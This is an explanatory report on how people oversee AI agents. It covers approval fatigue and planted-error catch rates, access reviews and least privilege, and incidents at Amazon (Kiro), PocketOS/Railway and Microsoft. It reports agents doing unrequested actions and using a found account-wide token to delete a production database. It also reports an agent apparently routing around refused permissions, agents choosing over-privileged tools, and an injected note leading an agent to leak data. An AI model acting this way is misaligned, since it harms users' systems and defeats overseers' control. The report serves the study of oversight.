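Choosing "ask" was understandable, because a "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride the user had requested as well as the lounge pass. Every action involving private information overreached, so "never" would have had no downside there, but participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". In 24 of the 56 cases where participants were prompted about a kind of action they had earlier said an assistant should never take, they approved it.

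Overreach in this experiment means any action that nobody had asked for, so some of the approvals were sensible. For example, 30 of the 34 people in the case-by-case group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. The stakes were imaginary, and participants made the whole day's decisions in a couple of minutes. Yan also assigned the last recruits to the rules group without randomising, although the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the participants assigned at random. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people do with standing rules than about how often they let real damage happen. People who select "ask" keep formal authority over every later request, but those in this group still approved two thirds of them.

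### What practitioners say about their own habits

Developers report a similar decline in care in their daily work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who were asked about permissions, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. About a fifth approved requests by default, and fewer than half said they read them carefully. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the real figures are probably worse.

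Nearly a third of the respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably, which saves effort and adds little risk if the agent really does make fewer bad requests. But interviewees also described becoming less careful for reasons unrelated to the agent's record, such as deadlines and too many prompts. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

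Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't interpret repeated approvals as a preference. Some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past answers and then answer for them. If the user had been approving requests out of fatigue, such a system would grant standing access based on those approvals, and someone reading the record could think the user had wanted it.

In the survey, 82.2 percent of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is roughly what Anthropic's paid testers had. The testers may have approved some requests because they correctly believed nothing could go wrong, which is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's figures.

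An agent that is refused permission may reach the same result in a way that needs no approval. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while debugging. After a while it stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had tried to set. Experiments that count refusals rely on the assumption that a refused action doesn't happen.

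### How many of the five get through

The catch rates from the 1,053 testers can now be applied to the five dangerous requests in a thousand.

| Catch rate | Dangerous requests refused | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | 0.85 | 4.15 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.68 | 4.32 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 0.25 | 4.75 |

Showing people fewer prompts to keep them alert could help, but they would still approve most dangerous requests. Suppose a company removes 900 harmless prompts, and its reviewers go from the tired catch rate to the fresh one. This would save them a lot of clicking and reduce the number of dangerous requests they approve from 4.75 to 4.15 out of five.

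This is also close to the best case, because whoever decides which prompts to remove doesn't know which requests are harmless. A broad allow-rule removes dangerous prompts along with safe ones. If a company keeps a share *s* of its prompts and the dangerous ones shrink in proportion, its reviewers catch 5 × *s* × *c* of the original five, where *c* is their new catch rate. To do as well as before, *c* has to rise to the old catch rate divided by *s*. Halving the prompts therefore requires doubling the catch rate from 5 percent to 10 percent, which rested reviewers might manage. Removing three quarters would require 20 percent, more than the testers achieved even when fresh.

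Yan's results suggest the same thing, although an 18-action day is probably too short to tire anyone. Participants who saw ten prompts were no stricter than those who saw eighteen. They approved 46 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with 40 percent in the eighteen-prompt group.

Cutting prompts helps much more if something else reliably reviews the requests that people no longer see. At the classifier's catch rate of 89 percent, an average of 0.55 of the five dangerous requests would get through. But this gain comes from the classifier being a better reviewer, not from the reduction in prompts.

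### Why people miss bad requests

Approval fatigue explains little of the testers' failure to catch dangerous commands. They were already missing 83 percent of them near the start of a session, and their catch rate fell by 12 percentage points over the session.

Some of those early misses may come from habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated event. A developer who has clicked "yes" thousands of times at work probably brings the habit to a new session, so an hour's rest wouldn't remove it. Fatigue also raises approval rates, but it should pass with a break.

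Rarity is another cause, and psychologists have long studied its effect on people who search images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, and misses rose from 7 to 30 percent. Trained professionals such as radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who rarely find anything sometimes get into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly.

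The agent experiments are at least consistent with people missing more bad requests when those requests are rare, although approving commands is a different task from searching X-rays. Testers who each met one dangerous command in a session caught it 13.6 percent of the time. In Yan's experiment, seven of the 18 actions were overreach, and people who reviewed every action caught 60 percent of those. The experiments differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to rarity alone. If rarity does matter, people could catch an even smaller share of bad requests in ordinary work, because researchers have to plant them more often than they naturally occur.

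Safer agents will then probably make their reviewers worse at catching bad requests, because those requests become even rarer, but the total risk can still fall. Suppose a better model makes one dangerous request per thousand instead of five. Even a reviewer who approves everything would let only one through, while a fresh reviewer of the older model would let through an average of 4.15.

Prompts also often leave out what the reviewer needs to know. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 reports of file misuse and found that this was a factor in 31. Automatic approval was involved in 80, and some reports involved both. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into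 a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a careful reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. With a conventional short description, volunteers caught 45 percent of the bad requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 57 percent, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps raised it to 68 percent. When the prompt also connected the relevant steps into one statement of what the action would do, volunteers caught 76 percent. This last increase may have been due to chance, but the difference between the plainest and fullest prompts was large.

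Better prompts had drawbacks too. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest version and 16 with the plainest, which would add nearly five hours over 1,000 requests. Volunteers also refused more legitimate requests, 14 percent compared with 8 percent. At those rates, a reviewer handling the thousand requests would stop about 1.5 more of the five dangerous ones and about 58 more of the harmless ones. Many people would respond by turning the prompts off. Both rates would probably be lower in practice, because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw a bad request every other time and had good reason to be suspicious.

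More information can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned a web-browsing agent's display to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display. In these studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified doing so by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process.

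People use similar shortcuts at work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers who struggled to review an agent's code sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. A reviewer who did this would have missed every silent defect that Dissanayake and colleagues planted, because the checks passed each time.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

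Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to take over in the rare cases when the machine fails. Rest won't restore an unused skill the way it may relieve fatigue.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026), a position paper, argues that when people oversee AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer has to understand the task well enough to judge each step, remember the agent's plan and follow output that arrives faster than anyone can read it. But people who use an agent do less of the underlying work themselves, so over time they lose touch with the details and rely more on whether the agent's account sounds plausible. Newcomers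 may never learn to do the work themselves.

There is some direct evidence that skill matters. Among Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, self-described beginners in Python caught 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. There is much less evidence that overseeing agents destroys this skill. In the same experiment, frequent users of agents did no better or worse than people who used them less. That result shows no sign of a gradual decline, but it can't rule one out, because the experiment had 36 participants and took no measurements over time. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people weren't supervising an agent. A proper test would follow the same overseers for months and regularly measure how many planted errors they catch.

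Mitchell and colleagues also worry that approvals from tired overseers could affect the agents themselves. Developers often train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of the results. A tired overseer approves quickly and is easily satisfied by a fluent explanation. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favor confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers then have even less reason to look closely, their approvals become less informative, and the next round of training uses those approvals too. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is the measure of success and people approve things they wouldn't have approved on closer inspection.

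Each link in this loop is plausible, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. But they call the loop "potential" and present no measurements of it occurring in an agent. Whether it occurs depends on how developers use approval data. A developer who checked a sample of approvals against careful reviews could discard the worthless ones, which is close to what the paper recommends.

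One of the three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The evidence supports the objection somewhat more than this reply suggests. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they caught then rose from 28 percent in the first half to 51 percent in the second. Practice may explain some of the increase, but people apparently can improve within an hour or two when they find out what they missed, though they seldom find out in ordinary use.

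They argue that better tools are necessary but won't solve the problem alone, because explanations still need an attentive reader and no display can make up for a ten-hour shift or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that tools can help a good deal, at least for people who expect trouble.

The last objection is that aligned AI systems, which reliably do what people want, won't need overseers. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the preferences of worn-out reviewers would teach systems the wrong lessons. They say less about having another AI model do the review. Their remedies include automatic checks, but only to supplement human review and only for matters that require no judgment. Anthropic's classifier makes judgments about what the user wanted, and it caught more than six times as many dangerous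 commands as the testers did. Somebody would still have to oversee the classifier, so the same problem would remain, though with fewer decisions to review.

Their remedies for human reviewers include batch review, breaks and planted errors. In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work before the user examines it, so the user sees related changes together. Claude Code users' greater willingness to reject whole plans suggests that batch review could help. However, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants reviewed a finished unit of work and still missed 61 percent of the silent defects. None of these experiments compared batch review with step-by-step approval of the same work, so any advantage is untested.

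Breaks and rotation between tasks are sensible responses to a catch rate that falls over a session, but the testers' figures suggest that even breaks that restored people completely would bring them back only to about 17 percent. Two reviewers who each catch 13.6 percent of bad requests would together catch about 25 percent if their mistakes were independent and either could block a request. A majority vote among several such reviewers would lower the catch rate, because most of them would usually approve. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this limit in a field experiment, where pooling more people's judgments generally reduced misses, but not in a condition where targets were rare and individuals already missed more than half of them.

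Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, are the best tested of the three as a measure of oversight, since most of the evidence on catch rates comes from them. They are more direct than tracking how long reviewers take, a measure that has also been applied to doctors and judges. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed canary could trigger a break or retraining for the reviewer, but they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could misuse in performance reviews.

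It's less clear that planted errors make people more vigilant. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that the effect of a visible failure may wear off quickly.

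An employer would also need to plant many bad requests to judge one person. A reviewer who catches 17 percent of them would miss all ten in a set of ten about one time in six, and a reviewer who catches 5 percent would miss all ten about three times in five. Ten planted requests are therefore too few to tell the two reviewers apart reliably, but adding more makes bad requests more common than they are in the work the test is supposed to represent.

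## Amazon's Kiro outage and the access agents inherit

A reviewer can refuse only the requests she receives. If an agent already has access to a system and doesn't have to ask before acting, only its permissions limit what it can do. Agents often work with the access of whoever starts them, and companies set most of these permissions for human employees, who leave many of them unused.

### The December outage

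In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer went down in one region of mainland China. Customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use this tool to track their spending. The outage got little attention until February 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had played a part in it.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers didn't need it in this case. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent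 resolve the issue "without intervention".

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected". Amazon said Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. It called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence, saying any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had inquired about it.

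The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that the outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out. The company wrote an internal post-mortem but did not publish it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The account of what the agent did therefore depends on anonymous sources.

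Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree much less about access. The sources said the agent could do whatever its operator could do, and Amazon said the operator could do more than expected. If both are right, Kiro got its access because somebody gave a role too many permissions and AWS let its tools use the role of whoever started them. Neither decision required anyone to consider whether Kiro should be able to delete a live service.

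When Amazon says the permissions were "broader than expected", it comes close to saying that nobody had approved the full set. Amazon hasn't explained how the role became so broad, and a "misconfigured" role may be the result of a single mistake rather than a gradual buildup of access. The outage is therefore good evidence that an agent can hold authority nobody meant to give it, but weak evidence of privilege creep.

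It's also unclear from Amazon's statements and the published accounts of the newspaper's report whether Kiro asked for approval before the deletion. If Kiro asks by default, either the engineer approved the deletion or somebody had set Kiro to act without asking. An approval would mean the engineer missed a bad request, like those missed in the experiments with planted commands. A setting that let Kiro act without asking would resemble an allow-rule in Claude Code.

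Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But most engineers would probably hesitate to delete a live service to repair it, so an overly broad role could go unnoticed for years. An agent that doesn't hesitate turns the same mistake into an outage. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. If so, Amazon identified the right fault, but it existed before this engineer's error and extended beyond it.

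### The peer-review rule

After the outage, Amazon trained staff and introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack noted that the company didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

Reviewing access is also different from reviewing actions. A colleague who agrees that an engineer needs production access for a repair hasn't seen the commands an agent will run an hour later. If the rule does require a colleague to check each change, it restores the second approval that was missing in December but gives Amazon's engineers more to review. The company was already pushing them to use Kiro, with a goal of 80 percent weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026). A study by He and colleagues found that human review became thinner when another company set an ambitious target for AI-assisted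 work.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. The executive in charge wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

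Amazon says that only one of the retail incidents involved AI and that no AI-written code contributed to any of them. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The agent didn't need permission to change anything, because a person with permission did what it suggested. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agent had some real authority without any access to the website. Least privilege would not have prevented this incident, though it might well have prevented the one in December.

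### The token at Railway

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway.

The agent had been working on a problem in staging, a separate environment for testing. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that the token could do more.

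Railway's own post-mortem confirms most of this. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token was long-lived and covered everything in the customer's account, the broadest access Railway offers. Customers could have created tokens limited to one project or one environment, but the setup process didn't make it obvious which kind to choose, and the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work needed.

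Railway's systems then treated the agent's request like any other with a valid token. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a request through the API, the interface for software, deleted the volume at once. Railway staff knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard.

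PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane at first believed the backups were gone too, but they had only disappeared from the customer's view, and Railway also keeps separate copies for disaster recovery. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, by 27 April.

Railway then applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. The token kept its permissions, but one of its most dangerous uses became reversible. A delay is a good remedy for an action that somebody will notice within two days, and it doesn't depend on a tired reviewer. But it can't undo a leak once an agent has sent data to the wrong person.

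Kiro apparently used the role of the engineer who started it, while Cursor used a token that nobody had given it for the task. The agent at PocketOS therefore inherited access more haphazardly, since it could use any credentials it found on the machine. Neither case involved a break-in, and the excess access existed before the agent started work. Whoever created the PocketOS token was entitled to create an account-wide one but didn't know they were doing so. So the deletion meets the test for authority that nobody decided to grant, although the excess came from one uninformed choice at the start rather than many small ones.

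Each party emphasised causes other than its own. Amazon, which sells Kiro to its customers, blamed access controls. Railway admitted that its token design was at fault but also wrote at length about how agents misjudge what they are doing. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that Crane, who had chosen the agent, put more weight on Railway's permissions and backups than on the model's behaviour. They can all be right, because either better judgment by the agent or narrower access would have prevented the damage.

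### Why people don't take access back

Unlike missing permissions, surplus ones don't draw complaints, so nothing prompts anyone to withdraw access once it is no longer needed. Test access often outlasts the test for this reason, as Microsoft discovered when attackers got in through an old test application.

Revoking a permission can also break something. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists in managing company access how many permissions in medium and large organisations are excessive. Their average estimate was 22.8 percent. If a manager reviewing permissions finds one she doesn't recognise, and it is no more likely than the others to be excessive, there is about a three in four chance that an employee needs it. If she revokes a permission that is needed, the employee will complain within days, and everyone will know who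 caused the problem. If she keeps one she should have revoked, probably nothing will happen for years, and if something does, few people will trace it to her.

Much like the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, she is better off signing than refusing. Keeping the permission may even be the right choice for the company when only people can use it. Keeping it becomes riskier when an agent starts working through the same account, even though the manager's list looks the same, because the agent may use a permission that would probably have gone unused for years.

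Software developers behave in a similar way. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid, 2023), 19 app developers described how they choose which permissions to request from phone users. They added permissions when they built new features, when a code library required them, or when the app produced errors without them. Some requested several overlapping permissions because they weren't sure which one they needed. The developers rarely removed any. Of the 309 British phone users in the same study, 57.9 percent had never withdrawn a permission they had granted. They saw no reason to, didn't know how, or hadn't thought about it.

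Agents add to the problem because their value lies in working out for themselves how to do a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start.

The best data on access that individuals have granted and forgotten is older. For *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked 214 people to install a browser extension that read the list of outside services connected to their Google accounts. Of these, 143 had at least one third-party app with access to their data, and they had six on average. Eighty percent of them rarely or never reviewed the list. A third were shown at least one app in the survey that they couldn't remember authorising. Apps had held access for an average of 285 days, and one had held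 it for almost seven years.

Some participants had deleted an app from their phone and assumed that this also ended its access to their Google account. Once they saw the list of connected apps, 43 percent of those who had any wanted to remove at least one. This suggests that apps kept their access largely because people had no occasion to review it. However, the survey recorded only what participants wanted to do, and people often don't follow through.

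In *OAuthHub* (2026), researchers installed 62 apps that connect to Google accounts and compared the access each one requested with what its advertised functions needed. They judged that 50 of the apps (81 percent) asked for too much. Some asked to write to a person's whole Google Drive when they needed only certain folders. The researchers couldn't inspect the apps' code, so they inferred each app's needs from its description and may have missed some legitimate uses. But apps get this kind of excess access when they are first connected, so regularly removing old apps wouldn't take it away from the ones a person keeps.

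### How much access goes unused

The largest recent figures on company permissions come from Oso and Cyera, two firms that sell products for managing access and data risk. Oso's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) describes their analysis of 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. According to Oso, workers used 4 percent of their permissions over 90 days.

The two firms describe this number differently. In Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), the 96 percent are workers who took no action in most applications during the 90 days. The 4 percent who acted used 17 percent of their permissions.

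These figures are hard to reconcile. If 4 percent of workers were active, used 17 percent of their permissions, and held as many permissions as everyone else, workers as a whole would have used only about 0.7 percent of their permissions, not 4 percent. To reach 4 percent, each active worker would need to hold nearly six times as many permissions as the average worker. That's possible, since people who use a system heavily often have more access to it, but neither firm says that active workers had more. The 17 percent figure is probably more useful because it leaves out people who never opened the application. Even by that measure, active workers left most of their access unused.

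People may also need permissions they rarely use. An accountant may use one only to close the books at the end of the year, and an engineer may hold one only for emergencies. Under a 90-day window, both would usually count as waste. If the company revoked the accountant's permission, she would notice the next time she had to close the year's books, although Cyera claims that companies can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing".

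Another choice in the analysis makes access look *less* excessive. Oso counts a permission as used if a worker uses it once, so someone who can read 1,000 documents and opens one counts as having fully used her read permission. By number of records, workers opened only 9 percent of the sensitive data they could access.

Oso acknowledges that the sample consists of companies that already pay for tools to manage access and data risk. These companies may manage access better than most, or they may have bought the tools because they had a problem. Both firms also stand to gain from reporting a large number. But other sources give similar results. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites another vendor's analysis, which found that cloud account holders used 1 percent of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub,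 99.8 percent of which had more privilege than they needed. The share varies with the method, but a large surplus of permissions seems to be normal.

Oso and Cyera warn that agents will exercise the unused 96 percent. Their data can't establish that, because it describes human workers, and Oso labels its comparison with agents "illustrative". Experimental results are more moderate. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful one more than 30 percent of the time.

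*FORTIS* (2026) found similar behaviour in leading models even when no attacker was trying to mislead them. When a user asked them to do something to several items, models tended to choose a tool that could act across all resources, although they could have used a narrower tool on each item in turn. They also treated a missing optional feature in the narrower tool as a reason to use the more powerful one. So agents often use more access than the job needs, though not everything available to them, and an agent with an employee's full access has many tools it could use unnecessarily.

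*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested instructions telling agents to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry at the same privilege level before moving up. It also proposed training models to use higher privileges only as a last resort. These habits would be useful, but least privilege is supposed to limit the damage when an agent's judgment fails, so it can't depend on that judgment.

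### Access reviews and their own rubber stamp

Financial and health regulations require many companies to hold periodic access reviews of the kind NIST recommended. A review at a large organisation may involve hundreds of managers and more than 100,000 permissions.

These reviews remove very few permissions. Baumer and colleagues cite a case in which managers revoked 1.2 percent of the permissions they reviewed. Specialists estimated that 22.8 percent of permissions are excessive, though they were not describing this company. If their estimate held there and every revocation was correct, the managers caught about 5 percent of the excessive permissions. Anthropic's paid testers caught dangerous commands at a similar rate after 50 or more prompts, but the comparison is rough because it relies on that estimate.

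Reviewers can do far better in the right conditions. Baumer and colleagues had 102 students review a fictitious marketing department's 160 permissions, half of which were excessive, using a one-page guide to each team's work. After the review, 21.6 percent of the remaining permissions were excessive, down from 50 percent. This works out to revoking about three quarters of the excessive permissions, along with roughly one in eight of the needed ones.

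The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per decision. At that speed, reviewing 100,000 permissions would take about 230 hours, or little more than an hour each for 200 managers. So lack of time can't fully explain why real reviews remove so few permissions. The students had a document listing who needed what, whereas managers often have to review roles with obscure names and no description. Excessive permissions were also more common in the experiment than specialists think is the case in practice, which probably made the students more willing to revoke access.

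Baumer and colleagues also tested whether preselecting an answer helps. With "keep" already selected, students finished in 19 minutes instead of 26 and did no worse. With "remove" selected, they revoked more permissions, but more of the ones they revoked were needed and the share of excessive permissions left over didn't fall. Two students seem to have submitted the preselected answer for all 160 permissions, so one of them kept everything and the other revoked everything. (Two of the four authors work for Nexis, the company whose review software the experiment used.)

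Making people justify their decisions has limits too. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues that when his company required a note with each decision, one user filled every box with question marks.

Companies usually can't see this failure in their own figures. ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, guidance from a professional association for IT auditors, recommends tracking the share of permissions that each review removes, and suggests holding reviews less often if they change little. That makes sense when few permissions need removing, but the share is also low when reviewers approve everything without checking. A company that followed this advice could cut back on reviews where nobody was reading the list. Here too, planted errors could show whether reviewers are checking the permissions.

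### Access that expires

Automatic expiry removes access without waiting for anyone to review it. Google's Android has done this on phones since 2020. If someone doesn't open an app for a few months, the system withdraws its access to sensitive things such as location and contacts, and the app has to ask again. If the system withdraws access the user still wants to give, they only have to answer one extra prompt.

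Balash and colleagues proposed a similar rule for apps connected to Google accounts, and their results support basing it on disuse instead of age. Participants wanted to keep 76 percent of their oldest apps but only 56 percent of their newest. Recent use was a much better guide. The odds that someone wanted to remove an app were about one-sixth as high if they had used it within the past month. Ninety-one percent said they would accept reapproving apps at least once a year. More than half even wanted apps to ask each time they accessed the account, which would probably cause approval fatigue.

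Expiring permissions after a period of disuse works because people mostly use the access they need, so long disuse suggests that they no longer need it. Agents make use a less reliable sign of need. If an agent works through an employee's account and habitually chooses broader tools than necessary, the log will record recent use of permissions that neither the employee nor the task required, and the system would then keep those permissions active. A fixed end date avoids this problem, but it also cuts off access that people still need.

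Just-in-time access goes further by granting only what the current task requires. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a small model that reads the description of an office task and predicts which permissions an agent will need. Compared with giving the agent everything, limits based on the employee's department cut exposure, weighted by the risk of each permission, by 27.9 percent. Adding the task-by-task prediction raised this to 84.4 percent. But 21 percent of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed, more than twice the limit Noyan had set beforehand for practical use. The tasks came from an invented company, so results in real work could be better or worse.

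At that rate, about 210 of every 1,000 tasks would stop or send a request to a person, and habitual approvals would gradually erode the system's benefits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge such systems by how often they wrongly refuse tasks and how much they burden users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

Even perfect just-in-time access might not have prevented the AWS outage. An agent repairing a production service may need permission to change it, and the same permission may let the agent delete it. Just-in-time access limits when an agent can do damage, but how much damage it can do depends on how finely the system divides permissions.

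### An identity for the agent

Oso, like Microsoft, recommends giving every agent its own account with minimal permissions, starting it in read-only mode and widening its access one step at a time. With its own account, Kiro's access would not have depended on which engineer started it, so it would not have inherited an engineer's overly broad role. Someone would also have had to decide what Kiro could do in production. The logs would show which actions were the agent's, so a company could remove the permissions the agent didn't use.

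There is little evidence yet on how well separate accounts for agents work in practice, and they add to the lists that managers already approve without much thought. An agent's account can also accumulate permissions, as an employee's does. Because an agent doesn't change jobs or leave the company, its access wouldn't get even the few reviews that those events prompt for employees.

A separate account might not have helped PocketOS either, because Cursor could read a token on the user's machine and Railway accepted that token from anyone. To prevent this, a company has to give the agent its own credentials and also keep it away from other people's. Railway now recommends that agents connect through a service that issues short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's machine, and lets the customer choose which projects the agent can reach. Railway still offers account-wide tokens, so a customer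 who switches to the new service is protected only after finding and deleting any old account-wide tokens.

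## Trial access that stayed and trial access with written limits

Railway's old tokens keep working until a customer finds and deletes them. Access granted for a trial can persist in the same way, even though everyone involved may have expected it to be temporary. That expectation can also make people more willing to grant a lot of access at the start, because they assume somebody will revoke it later. Microsoft left an old test application's access in place. By contrast, Utah set written limits on a medical AI trial before it began, including an end date for the permission.

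### A test application at Microsoft

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected an attack on its corporate systems by a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. According to Microsoft, the attackers got into an old test environment, found a test application with elevated access to the corporate environment, and used that access to reach corporate email accounts. The case shows only that access granted for a test can remain after the test ends, and no AI system was involved.

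Although the application belonged to a test environment, its permissions were broad enough to let other programs read staff mailboxes. A separate environment keeps a program away from live systems only as long as nobody gives the program permission to reach them.

Microsoft's account doesn't explain why a test application had such broad access. Perhaps a realistic test required email, and the company's own was the easiest to use. The account also leaves out which team owned the application, when it received its access and whether anyone had planned to revoke that access.

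Microsoft said that if a team set up the same test environment today, mandatory policy would require multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity when signing in) and other protections. It also said the attack showed that it needed to move faster and give security more weight relative to business risk. The sign-in protections would have made the environment harder to break into, but they wouldn't have reduced what the application could do once an attacker was inside.

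Its advice to customers, which addresses the leftover access more directly, is to check every account and application for high privileges, and to look hardest at any that are unrecognised, unused or have more access than they need. It also recommends removing mailbox permissions that applications no longer need and limiting the rest to particular mailboxes. This is sound advice, but it depends on the kind of review in which managers leave almost all access in place. A forgotten test application is hard to review because the people who knew its purpose may have moved on.

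### The terms of Utah's prescription trial

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive particular state rules for individual companies for a limited time. The office's first agreement on a clinical use of AI was with Doctronic, whose AI system answers health questions and can now renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the program the first state-approved one in the country to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions.

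The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. The directors of the office and of the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it, as did Doctronic's chief executive. The agreement runs for 12 months from the last signature, dated 24 October 2025. The state announced it on 6 January 2026, more than two months into the term.

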